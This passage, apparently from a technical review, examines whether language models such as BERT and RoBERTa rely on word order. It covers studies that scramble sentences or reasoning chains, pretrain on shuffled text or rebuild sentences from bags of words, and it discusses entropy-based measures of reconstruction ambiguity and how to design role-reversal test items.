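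which is 0 if no answer changes and 1 if accuracy falls to chance. On CoLA, the grammar task, accuracy fell to 50.7%, a sensitivity of 0.99. On the other five tasks it stayed between 75.7% and 89.4%, for sensitivities between 0.49 and 0.21.

On CoLA, the models labelled most scrambled sentences ungrammatical rather than guessing. The scrambled sentences were indeed ungrammatical, but this label counted as correct only for the half that had been ungrammatical before scrambling.

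Pham and colleagues argue that a model that truly understood language would reject scrambled sentences or answer at chance. That seems too strict for some tasks. Most readers would still call a review positive if it contained the words "thrilling", "film" and "performances" in scrambled order. The evidence against the models is stronger on QNLI, where the researchers also swapped two nouns in each question. One passage described a man named Phillips managing the Apollo programme. RoBERTa assigned 99% confidence to the passage answering the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" On average, 94.3% of the models' QNLI answers stayed the same after such swaps.

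Pham and colleagues traced part of this behaviour to 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads, which matched similar words in the question and the passage regardless of their position. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy on the chosen QNLI items from 100% to 75.5%, about halfway to chance, while disabling 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%.

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each inference item so that no word stayed in its original place. They made 100 scrambled versions of each item and gave them to several models trained on MultiNLI. On one MultiNLI set, RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the items correctly in normal word order. For 98.7% of the items, it labelled at least one scrambled version correctly.

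This figure sounds alarming, but pure guessing would produce a higher one. A system that guesses independently among three labels gets at least one hit in $q$ tries with probability

$$1 - \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^q.$$

If each guess has a one-in-three chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct guess in ten is 98.3%. With 100 guesses, the chance that all are wrong is about $2.5 \times 10^{-18}$. Sinha and colleagues concede in a footnote that their measure approaches 100% as $q$, the number of permutations per example, grows. They also write that permuting the words can raise accuracy from 90.5% to 98.7%, but choosing the successful permutations requires knowing the labels.

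They also report stricter measures. The table compares RoBERTa's results with those expected from guessing and from a bag-of-words reader that matches RoBERTa's accuracy when the words are in normal order.

| Measure | Guesser | Bag-of-words reader | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with at least one of 100 scrambled versions labelled correctly | nearly 100% | 90.6% | 98.7% |
| Items with more than a third of versions labelled correctly | about 48% | 90.6% | 79.4% |
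| Share of versions labelled correctly, for items right in normal order | 33.3% | 100% | 70.7% |
| Share of versions labelled correctly, for items wrong in normal order but with at least one hit | about 33.3% | no such items | 38.3% |

Across all items, these shares imply an accuracy of about 67% on scrambled text, compared with 90.6% on normal text. RoBERTa therefore did far better than guessing on scrambled text, but it did not treat text purely as a bag of words.

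Counting the items for which a model labels at least one scramble correctly, which gives RoBERTa's 98.7%, can misrank models by how closely they resemble a bag-of-words model. InferSent, the older sentence-vector model, correctly labelled 84.2% of the scrambled versions of items it had got right, so it behaved more like a bag-of-words model than RoBERTa did. Yet it labelled at least one scramble correctly for only 90.4% of items. RoBERTa scored higher because its answers varied more from one scramble to the next, which gave it more chances to get one right by luck. On the first round of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa scored 89.7% on the at-least-one measure, although it correctly labelled only 39.2% of the scrambled versions of items it had got right.

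Sinha and colleagues also gave two experts in the task 200 scrambled items, all of which RoBERTa had labelled correctly. The experts labelled 58.1% and 37.8% correctly. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the experts did much worse than RoBERTa, but the choice of items guaranteed RoBERTa a score of 100%. The experts' scores do show that people find such text hard to label.

Finally, the researchers trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled text. Its accuracy on normal items barely changed (90.5% before, 90.8% after), but the share of items with at least one hit fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. Random guessing would have kept that share near 100%, so the retrained model must have given nearly every scrambled item the same label.

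### Pretraining on shuffled text

In a companion study, *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned it on normal text. This model scored on average only 3.3 points lower than a normally pretrained RoBERTa. Even on PAWS, where a system must decide whether two sentences with mostly the same words are paraphrases, accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 89.7%.

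To test whether these tasks required word order, the researchers also shuffled the fine-tuning examples and tested the models on normal sentences. Accuracy hardly changed on QNLI and on QQP, the task of spotting duplicate questions. It fell noticeably on the others, especially CoLA, PAWS and the inference task RTE. So on those tasks, the model pretrained on shuffled text must have learned to use word order during normal fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it knew little grammar. It chose correctly between a singular and a plural verb 59.0% of the time when another noun came between the verb and its subject, compared with 91.2% for the normally pretrained model and 50% for chance.

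The fine-tuning experiment also suggests that strange input can cause problems. On three tasks, after fine-tuning on shuffled examples, the model pretrained on shuffled text did better on normal test sentences than the model pretrained on normal text. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the normally pretrained model represented shuffled and normal text so differently that what it learned from the shuffled examples did not carry over to normal sentences.

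A RoBERTa without position codes scored only 57.2% on PAWS. This was puzzling because position codes should have been of little use in pretraining if the shuffled text contained no information about order. The score was low partly because the model also lacked position codes during fine-tuning, so it couldn't learn order then. But *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) found that the shuffled text also still contained some information about the original order.

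RoBERTa splits many words into pieces before processing them, so *shuffling* might become *shuff* and *ling*. Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before this splitting, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. The model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions belong together.

Chance left some order too. A random shuffle of $n$ words keeps any given pair of neighbours side by side and in the same order with probability

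$$\frac{(n-1)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

On average, a fifth of the neighbouring pairs in a five-word sentence survive, but only 4% of those in a 25-word sentence.

Even when the words were shuffled after the splitting, a position still gave a clue to the word there, because position 25 exists only in long sentences, and long sentences tend to contain different words from short ones. Ravishankar and colleagues confirmed this with small models. The position codes developed no pattern when they filled all sentences with words drawn at random from one distribution, but a pattern came back when they used different distributions for short and long sentences.

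They also trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence, using a model's internal representations of the words. It was right 80.4% of the time for normal RoBERTa, 71.8% for the model pretrained on shuffled text, and 50.2% for the one without position codes. The sentences were in normal order, so the position codes supplied the order. The result shows that the model pretrained on shuffled text preserved this information, not that it had learned the rules of English word order.

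Some tasks still suffered from shuffled pretraining after normal fine-tuning. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | What a system must do | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | No position codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name after reading a news story | 72.8 | 60.4 | 23.5 |
| Winograd schemas | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
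| WinoGrande | The same, with items filtered to remove cues | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| CommitmentBank | Judge whether a text commits its author to an embedded claim | 87.4 | 82.5 | 75.0 |

One Winograd schema is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". A reader has to know that Sid did the explaining, which English conveys through word order. On Winograd schemas, the model pretrained on shuffled text did no better than the one without position codes. Ravishankar and colleagues note that the makers of ReCoRD and WinoGrande, where shuffling also greatly reduced performance, had filtered out items that systems could solve from superficial cues. The small average loss that Sinha and colleagues found therefore depended partly on their choice of tasks.

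Studies are still hard to compare because they shuffle words in different ways. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) criticises earlier work for this and for having no common scale for how much order each method destroys. For large models, *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) measured how well models trained on shuffled, reversed or otherwise altered language could predict more text of the same kind. Bigger models learned these languages better and were less sensitive to structure. This is evidence about what models can learn from disordered text, and does not show that models trained on normal text ignore order.

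### Shuffled chains of thought

Current models often write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of that text matters. They had three models write ten chains each for 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers altered the chains, returned each one to the model that had written it, and added the words "Thus, the answer is" to make the model answer immediately. Otherwise, the model could have solved the problem again. DeepSeek, for example, solved 46.3% of the problems with no chain when it could write freely, and none when it had to answer at once.

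The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with results for programming problems on the right.

| Chain | AIME: OLMo | AIME: GPT-OSS | AIME: DeepSeek | Code: OLMo | Code: GPT-OSS | Code: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 46.3 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| All words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 | 0.3 | 31.1 | 27.2 |
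| Words replaced at random | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| No chain | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 21.8 | 0.0 |

With every word of the chain out of place, the models still scored between 62% and 90% on AIME. With words replaced at random, they scored between 0% and 3.3%. (The paper's text gives 2.67% as the upper figure, but its table has 3.33% for GPT-OSS.)

The models may still rely on word order to reason, since they wrote the chains in normal order before the words were shuffled. By the end of a chain, most of the reasoning is done and the answer usually appears in the text. In one chain that Chen and colleagues print, the correct answer, 70, appears seven times. A model couldn't find it just by picking the most common number, since 56 appears more often, but it has only a short list of candidates to choose from.

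To see how much the stated answer mattered, the researchers hid every occurrence of it from GPT-OSS. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%, and to 71.3% when they also shuffled the lines. So GPT-OSS could often work out the answer from what remained, and the order of the lines hardly mattered. But shuffling the lines leaves each one intact, and in the printed chain, a line with "21+49" would be enough to give the answer.

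Order mattered more once Chen and colleagues also hid the letters, leaving mainly numbers and symbols. With the answer hidden as well, GPT-OSS scored 68.1% with the lines in order and 51.8% with the lines shuffled. They didn't test shuffled words with the answers hidden, and that test is needed to interpret the scores of 62% to 90%.

The programming results also suggest that the models were retrieving answers. A model can pick a number out of shuffled words, but not a working program. When the words were shuffled, DeepSeek's score on code fell from 63.5% to 27.2%, and OLMo's fell from 55.9% to almost nothing. OLMo did worse with a shuffled chain than with no chain, so the shuffled text must have disrupted it.

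The researchers argue against one simple form of retrieval, choosing the answer that the chain states most often. They inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer, and GPT-OSS still scored 91.3% on chains in normal order. With all the words shuffled, it scored 64.9%, slightly above the 62.2% it scored on shuffled chains without the false answers. These results rule out a simple count, but the model could still be comparing the candidates with the question and rejecting 123 as unlikely.

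The random-word comparison is of limited use because the source of the replacement words is unclear. According to the paper, they followed the "word-frequency distribution of the reasoning chain". If they came from the same chain, an answer stated seven times would usually still appear, and it is hard to see why accuracy fell almost to zero. If they came from a pool of many chains, the answer would mostly disappear along with everything else about the problem. The comparison would then show that the model needed the chain's content, but not whether it used the answer or the reasoning.

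Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to extracting answers from existing chains, where their results support the claim that models tolerate some disorder. To get evidence about reasoning, an evaluator could cut each chain just before the answer first appears and shuffle the text before the cut. For AIME problems, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds that point by searching the chain for the correct answer as a standalone whole number. The cut would sometimes come early. On a set of mathematics problems, *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even models trained on chains written without access to the answer stated the correct answer in the first fifth of their reasoning about 36% of the time.

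Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a model can still give an answer that has become much less probable. *CRoS* (2026) shuffles the lines of a chain and measures how much the probability of the original answer falls. This would detect smaller effects of order, but a line that states the answer could still hide them.

### A harmless change for comparison

When a model's answers change after shuffling, an evaluator needs to know how many would have changed after any edit of similar size. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reviews studies in which synonyms and paraphrases alone lowered accuracy, and in which rewording the instructions changed the ranking of models. Pham and colleagues shuffled only items the models had got right, so any instability would lower the score and look like sensitivity to word order.

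Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much comparison with a harmless edit can matter when testing medical answers for bias. They gave 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. The difference, about 137 answers against 130, is well within statistical noise, but the 14.9% alone would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

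The harmless edit has to change about as much of the text as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues had a small Llama model decide whether patients could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of its decisions, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. They therefore had a language model write paraphrases of matching size, and used these to re-examine an earlier study that had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' medical decisions. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests remained significant. All five involved the smaller of two models and a version with more expressive language, and none involved gender.

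Running the same prompt several times is not an adequate substitute for comparing the edits with paraphrases. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edits changed the model's output more than random variation between runs did, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when the researchers compared them with paraphrases.

A method that rejects nearly every effect might be too insensitive to detect a real one. Yang and colleagues checked this by swapping the patient's gender and asking the models whether the patient was male. The two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after paraphrasing. The method also found a real bias in another task, in which a model had to tell from a biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by roughly 40%. The model was usually so confident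 that this changed few of its answers, only 0.7 percentage points more than paraphrasing did.

A null result doesn't prove that a model ignores gender. The medical samples were small, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which makes a real effect harder to detect. On MedQA, paraphrasing changed about as many answers as changing the gender did, so the changed answers are not evidence of gender bias.

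Finding a harmless edit to compare with shuffling is harder, because no edit can move nearly every word and still leave a normal sentence with the same meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) uses paraphrases as the nearest available comparison. It uses the internal activity of pairs of models to measure how far both represent the same sentences as similar to each other. The score was 0.47 with normal sentences, 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, and 0.22 when the model received scrambled sentences, so rewording alone can't explain the effect of scrambling.

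The strangeness of scrambled text might explain why agreement between the models fell so much after scrambling. Wu and Khosla also reversed the roles in sentences such as "The president advised the doctor", which changes the meaning and the word order but leaves a normal sentence. Agreement hardly changed. The fall after scrambling is therefore weak evidence that the models were keeping track of who did what to whom.

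## When word order can be rebuilt from the words, and when it is ambiguous

*Reconstruction* means using knowledge of language and the world to put a bag of words back into a likely order. For example, given the words *chewed*, *bone* and *dog* in any order, almost anyone will conclude that a dog chewed a bone. This is a problem for controls that scramble text or hide word order. The answer to "who did the chewing?" depends on order in principle, since it would be different for "the bone chewed the dog", but a capable model can rebuild the likely sentence from scrambled words and answer correctly.

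Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, tested how often this works. They took clauses from ordinary English text, cut each down to its verb, subject and object, and showed people the two nouns in random order. People correctly picked the noun that did the action about 89% of the time. Russian speakers scored about 87%, although the researchers had removed the case endings that usually mark who did what in Russian. A neural network trained on a similar task reached a median of 87% on texts in 30 languages. (It could see case endings in the languages that have them.)

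Guessing would score 50% on this task, but people score 89% without word order. A model's score of 89% on such clauses is therefore not evidence that it uses word order.

Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammatical cues such as word order are necessary in at most 10–15% of clauses. For clauses seen on their own, the share could be higher, because people who can't tell the subject from the object still guess right half the time. If every error came from such guessing, an error rate of 11% would mean that 22% of clauses were ambiguous without order. But on about 5% of the items, fewer than half of the participants were right, so the words must have suggested the wrong noun. The share of clauses that need order is therefore probably between 11% and 22%. It would be lower in running text, because context helps and because most clauses contain a pronoun, whose form often shows its role (*they*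 or *them*). With pronouns included, Mahowald and colleagues estimate that word order is redundant in about 95% of English clauses that have a subject and an object.

People did best when a living thing acted on an object, as in "guys cooked food", and worst on the reverse, as in "shops have owners". Clauses with two living participants were also fairly hard, because either could often be the doer. "Petrarch meets Laura" is as believable as "Laura meets Petrarch". Only about a tenth of the English clauses had two living participants, so a test drawn from ordinary text will contain few such clauses.

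### Rebuilding sentences by iterative shuffling

Seven different words have 7! = 5,040 possible orders, and a computer can score them all. Twenty-three words, the average length of a sentence in one standard collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, have about 2.6 × 10²². Malkin, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, therefore built a search that improves an order bit by bit. It relies on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to say how probable each order is:

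1. Start with the words in random order.
2. Cut the sentence at three to five points and consider ways to rearrange the pieces. GPT-2 has already calculated, at each point in the current order, how likely every other word is to come next. The search uses these figures to estimate which rearrangements would help.
3. Have GPT-2 score 128 of the most promising rearrangements in full. The estimates can be wrong, because moving a piece changes the text that comes before the later words.
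4. If the best rearrangement is more probable than the current order, keep it. Return to step 2, and stop after 128 rounds without an improvement.

Iterative shuffling moves whole pieces of a sentence, so a phrase already in the right order can stay together. Earlier methods built the sentence from left to right and could end up with leftover words that fitted nowhere. On the newspaper sentences, iterative shuffling scored 50.0 on BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share, where 100 means identical. The best left-to-right search scored 47.1 with the same model and about the same computing time. On average, GPT-2 assigned the rebuilt sentences slightly higher probability than the real ones, so a more thorough search with GPT-2 would not have brought them much closer to the originals.

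For short stretches of text, the researchers could score every possible order instead of searching. They took 50-token passages, kept the earlier tokens in order and treated the last few as a bag. GPT-2 ranked the true order first 98.5% of the time for two tokens and 83.0% for seven, which have 5,040 possible orders. It could use the preceding text, and it may have seen some of the passages before, since they came from a re-creation of its training data.

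GPT-2 could also use the inferred order. With all 50 tokens in order, it predicted the next token correctly 38.1% of the time. When the researchers averaged its predictions over all orders of the last seven tokens, giving more weight to the more probable orders, it scored 36.3%. When they weighted all orders equally, it scored 14.3%.

To see how this affects benchmarks, Malkin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on normal text from the GLUE tasks, then tested it on sentences in their original order, in random order, and in the order that iterative shuffling had rebuilt from the words. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on CoLA, where they are correlations.

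| Task | Original order | Random order | Rebuilt order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| CoLA | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

Putting the words in random order lowered BERT's score on MultiNLI by 18.2 points. Rebuilding the sentences with a search that used only those words restored 13.9 points. Most of the loss therefore came from BERT's difficulty with disordered text, because the words still contained the information it needed.

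Malkin and colleagues say that the words alone explain at least 95% of BERT's accuracy on tasks like MultiNLI. They get this figure by dividing the 79.4% accuracy reached with the words alone by BERT's normal 83.7%, but guessing would already score about a third. The share is still high, about 91%, if we count only the accuracy above that level. The 79.4% is also almost the same as the 79.8% of BoW-BERT, which Hessel and Schofield had trained on shuffled text.

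On CoLA, the grammar task, BoW-BERT had scored only 14.3, while BERT with rebuilt sentences scored 39.2, so a system can do much better than BoW-BERT with the words alone. Reconstruction works better partly because the words of many ungrammatical sentences in CoLA can't be arranged into a grammatical one, so the rebuilt sentences are still ungrammatical and BERT can still reject them. Capital letters and punctuation, which Hessel and Schofield had removed, probably helped too, since a capital usually shows which word came first.

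### Where rebuilding goes wrong

The longer a sentence is, the less its rebuilt version resembles the original. For Wikipedia sentences without punctuation, BLEU fell from 77.4 at five to nine words to 31.4 at 40 to 49 words. Three people compared 250 of these sentences with their rebuilt versions. For sentences of fewer than 20 words, they judged more than half of the pairs to have a similar or identical meaning, but the share dropped sharply for longer sentences.

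Malkin and colleagues conclude that the words of an English sentence can rarely form another sentence with substantially different information. Their ratings don't fully support this, because many rebuilt versions lost the original meaning, even among the short sentences. Some were nonsense, which a better language model might have avoided, but others were good sentences with a new meaning. For example, "Mao Zedong's philosophical essay furthered Marx and Lenin's thesis" was rebuilt so that Marx and Lenin wrote the essay and the thesis was Mao's. A reader who didn't know the history couldn't tell from the words alone which version was right.

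In other cases the search replaced an odd statement with a more ordinary one. A bet in which the "winner owes loser 50 dollars" became one in which the loser pays. "This much-needed paper fills a gap in the literature" became a paper that fills "a much-needed gap". For the bet, the ordinary word order is much more likely than the original, so a system that relies on reconstruction will confidently choose the wrong one.

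A model given scrambled text does not necessarily rebuild the original order. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) hid one word in each sentence, scrambled the sentence and had two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, fill in the missing word. The models' accuracy fell almost to zero in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian. They read the scrambled text once, whereas Malkin and colleagues had GPT-2 compare thousands of orders.

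Models trained to unscramble text can also fail. Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, trained small GPT-2 models to restore fully shuffled English. The models exactly restored 23% of spoken sentences, which averaged 12 words, but only 1% of sentences from books, which averaged 47. These rates probably understate what is possible, because the researchers deliberately started from models that had learned only from shuffled text.

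Exact restoration is also a strict criterion. In *Learning to Organize a Bag of Words into Sentences with Neural Networks*, Tao, Gao and colleagues (2021) report that the best system exactly restored 32% of Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 20 words. They point out that a bag can have more than one correct order, as with the words of "James sat next to the dog talking to himself". Given only those words, readers might disagree about whether James or the dog was sitting. A system that wrote "the dog sat next to James" would be marked wrong, although the words allow that order too.

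### Measuring the ambiguity

An *ambiguous reconstruction* is a bag of words that can be ordered into two or more sensible sentences with different meanings. To measure how ambiguous a bag is, write $P(o \mid b)$ for the probability that bag $b$ came from a sentence with order $o$. The uncertainty about the order is the entropy

$$H(O \mid b) = -\sum_o P(o \mid b)\log_2 P(o \mid b).$$

This is 0 bits if only one order is possible and 1 bit if two are equally likely. But a test asks for an answer, and several orders may give the same one. The probability of answer $a$ is the total probability of the orders that lead to it, and the uncertainty about the answer is

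$$H(A \mid b) = -\sum_a P(a \mid b)\log_2 P(a \mid b).$$

Suppose a bag can form four sentences, all equally likely:

- On Monday the nurse called the doctor.
- The nurse called the doctor on Monday.
- On Monday the doctor called the nurse.
- The doctor called the nurse on Monday.

The order has 2 bits of entropy. For the question of who made the call, the answer has 1 bit, because two orders give each answer. For the question of which day it was, the answer has zero entropy, so a system that ignores order can always answer correctly. An evaluator therefore has to judge ambiguity for the bag and the question together, because additional orders with the same meaning do not make the answer more ambiguous.

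A reader who sees only the bag of words $b$ does best by giving the likeliest answer, which is right with probability $\max_a P(a \mid b)$. Averaging this probability over a test gives the bag-of-words ceiling. If one answer has a probability of 0.95, the reader will be right on 95% of naturally occurring items with those words. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the reader can do no better than chance.

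The difference greatly affects how many items a test needs. Suppose a model that uses word order scores 97%. An evaluator would need about 1,070 items to separate that score from 95% by three standard errors, but only about ten to separate it from 50%.

These figures apply only if the items occur as often as they do in ordinary text. If an evaluator includes the likely and unlikely orders of each bag of words equally often, a system that always rebuilds the likely order will score 50%. But a model that does use word order may fail on the unlikely sentences because they are implausible, which is one reason to look for bags of words whose orders are equally plausible.

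Words with two senses create a different kind of ambiguity. "She waited by the bank" is unclear even with every word in its place, so word order doesn't help a reader interpret it. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) handles word order separately from its ambiguous words, in a control set with pairs such as "The doctor examined the patient" and "The patient examined the doctor".

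Training data is also ambiguous when two rules fit it equally well. If every training sentence is like "the dog chewed the bone", a model could learn that the first noun is the doer, or that the living thing is. Each sentence is clear, but the data don't determine which rule the model will learn. To find out, an evaluator needs test sentences for which the rules give different answers, such as "the bone chewed the dog".

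### An information measure for whole tasks

Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, wanted to know whether models cope with scrambled text when word order is redundant. They measured redundancy by mutual information, the average amount that a scrambled version $t$ reveals about the original sentence $s$:

$$I(S;T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid t)}{p(s)}\right].$$

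The true probability of a sentence $s$ given its scrambled words $t$, written $p(s \mid t)$, is unknown. A T5 language model trained to restore 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, each scrambled in six ways, provided an estimate. An ordinary T5 provided the estimate of $p(s)$. For a single sentence, the logarithm of $p(s \mid t)/p(s)$ is the pointwise mutual information (PMI).

The restoring model was tested on two sets of 1,000 invented sentences. In one set, the words alone showed who did what, as in "Sam throws the rock", and the model restored the order 94.8% of the time. In the other, either person could have been the doer, as in "Sam beats John", and it restored the order 50.6% of the time. The model had evidently learned to write good sentences but had to guess which person came first in the second set.

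The researchers then took items from seven tasks that RoBERTa had answered correctly, scrambled them, and recorded whether RoBERTa's answers stayed the same. On SST-2 (film reviews) and MRPC (paraphrases), the answers rarely changed, whatever the PMI. On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and COPA (choosing which of two statements best fits a given one), they changed much more often when PMI was low. On RTE, the inference task, consistency was close to random for sentences with low PMI. Across all tasks, higher PMI went with more stable answers, but the evidence is thin because the interval around the estimated effect of 1.87 runs from −0.09 to 3.67, which just includes zero.

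PMI also has a flaw as a measure of ambiguity. A random scramble reveals which words the sentence contains and nothing else. With exact probabilities, therefore, $p(s \mid t) = p(s)/p(b)$, where $p(b)$ is the total probability of all sentences with those words, and

$$\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid t)}{p(s)} = -\log_2 p(b).$$

The result depends only on how rare the combination of words is, not on whether one order is far more likely than the rest or two are equally likely. It can't be negative, because knowing which words a sentence contains can't make the true sentence less likely. But Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy report many negative values, which must come from errors in the two models' estimates. The differences they report between tasks may therefore partly reflect unusual wording, or how badly the restoring model did on each kind of text.

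$-\log_2 p(s \mid t)$ on its own is more useful for choosing test items. It is 0 bits when the words determine the order and 1 bit for each of two equally likely orders. The negative cases are still worth reading because some show real ambiguity. One original question asked how Donald Trump becoming president of the US would affect India, and the restoring model produced a question about how him becoming president of India would affect the US.

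### Choosing ambiguous items

To write items that can't be solved by reconstructing the word order, an evaluator can start with two participants who could each do the action and ask which of them did it. "The nurse called the doctor" has 60 distinct orders (5! divided by 2, because *the* occurs twice), so a program can list them all. For longer sentences, the program can run iterative shuffling from many random starting points, because a single run returns only one order and may miss an equally good one.

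The evaluator then scores the orders with several language models and adds up the probabilities for each answer. They might keep an item only if every model gives each answer a probability between 40% and 60%. Using several models guards against the quirks of any one of them. When Malkin and colleagues gave five versions of GPT-2 the words of a sentence about ibises, each version produced a different sentence.

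The scoring models should receive all the input the tested model will receive, including earlier sentences, the question and the answer options, since any of these can reveal the word order. Small grammatical clues can reveal it too. When Mahowald and colleagues examined 169 English clauses with pronouns, the form of a pronoun showed who did what in 66% of them. A singular verb can also identify the subject when only one noun is singular.

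Two groups of people should then check the items. One group should see each item's words in random order and say who did the action, as in the experiment by Mahowald and colleagues, which also included 20 easy items to catch participants who weren't paying attention. An even split in the answers isn't enough to show that an item is ambiguous, because people will also split evenly over words that make no sense in any order. The other group should therefore read both ordered sentences and confirm that they are believable and differ in meaning.

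With 20 judges per item, the standard error of an even split is 11 percentage points, and about a quarter of perfectly ambiguous items would fall outside the range of 40% to 60% by chance. Strictly enforcing that range would discard many good items, so the evaluator needs more judges or a wider range.

Finally, the evaluator should include both orders of each item, with opposite answers. Any system that ignores order will then score 50%, even if the screening missed a slight preference for one answer. To check the items, the evaluator can have a strong model rebuild the scrambled sentences and answer from its own versions. If it scores clearly above 50%, the items still contain a clue, perhaps in the punctuation or the question.

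A test built this way says little about how often a model makes mistakes in everyday text, where the words usually settle the matter.

### Tests that need a single order

When a test asks a model to rebuild a sentence from its words, ambiguity is a problem because a different but equally good sentence will be marked wrong. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore avoids ordinary sentences. Its benchmark, OrderProbe, uses 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with one conventional order. Five native speakers per language reviewed the candidates, and the researchers removed any whose characters could also form another established expression. They then tested twelve language models on all 23 other orders of each expression.

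When asked to answer directly, the models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions. People restored between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script. Reasoning first usually helped the models, and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20.1% to 62.2%. The researchers ran these tests between October 2025 and January 2026 on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the strongest current models may well do better.

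The models often explained what an expression meant while putting its characters in the wrong order. A model can therefore get the meaning from an unordered bag of characters without restoring their exact order, so failing to restore it doesn't show that the model would fail a question about the meaning.

To check whether the models had simply memorised the expressions, Kang and colleagues also tested them on invented ones. The models did worse on these, but the comparison is hard to interpret because an invented expression has no conventional order. Another order might have been just as reasonable as the one the researchers chose, so the invented expressions bring back the ambiguity that the fixed expressions were meant to avoid.

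Scrambled letters can be ambiguous too. Many people can read text in which the inner letters of each word are out of order, but *form* and *from* differ only in the order of their inner letters, so a reader can't tell them apart from the letters alone. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, looked for such words among the roughly 1.1 million distinct words of the British National Corpus. Only 0.12% had the same first, last and inner letters as another word. The figure rose to 1.27% when the first and last letters could move too.

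Some of these words are very common, so readers meet them more often than the small percentages suggest. Even the stricter kind of collision affected more than 2.5 million sentences. But context almost always settled which word was meant. When Sperduti and Moreo hid the word and had BERT choose between the candidates, it was right 96.6% of the time. The rest of the sentence was spelled normally, so this result doesn't show how well BERT reads scrambled text.

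In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the letters within each word of whole passages and asked GPT-4, then the leading model, to restore the original. It removed about 95% of the differences, measured by the single-letter edits needed to correct the text. They also asked it questions about scrambled news reports. For comparison, they replaced the letters with random ones to see how many questions GPT-4 could answer without a readable report. With scrambled letters, it kept 87.8% of the advantage that the normal report gave it over the report with random letters.

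*Word Form Matters* (2025) tested how much language models rely on a scrambled word's letters and how much on its context, by varying how many of the inner letters were scrambled and how many of the surrounding words were left in place. Sperduti and Moreo report that it found the word's form mattered more than the context. A model may therefore recognise a scrambled word mainly from its letters, but *form* and *from* have the same letters, so only the context can show which was meant.

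## Role reversals and why both versions must be plausible

A *reversal pair* is two sentences with the same words in which two participants swap roles, such as "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse". If both sentences describe believable events, the pair is a *plausible reversal*. Reversing "the dog chewed the bone" gives "the bone chewed the dog", which is not believable. How much an unbelievable reversal weakens a test depends on how the test designer uses it.

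### Two ways to use a reversal

A designer can use both sentences as test items and ask the same question about each, such as who made the call. The right answers are opposite, so a system that ignores word order scores 50%, even if the reversal is absurd. Given "the bone chewed the dog", such a system will presumably answer that the dog did the chewing, which is wrong for that sentence but right for the normal one.

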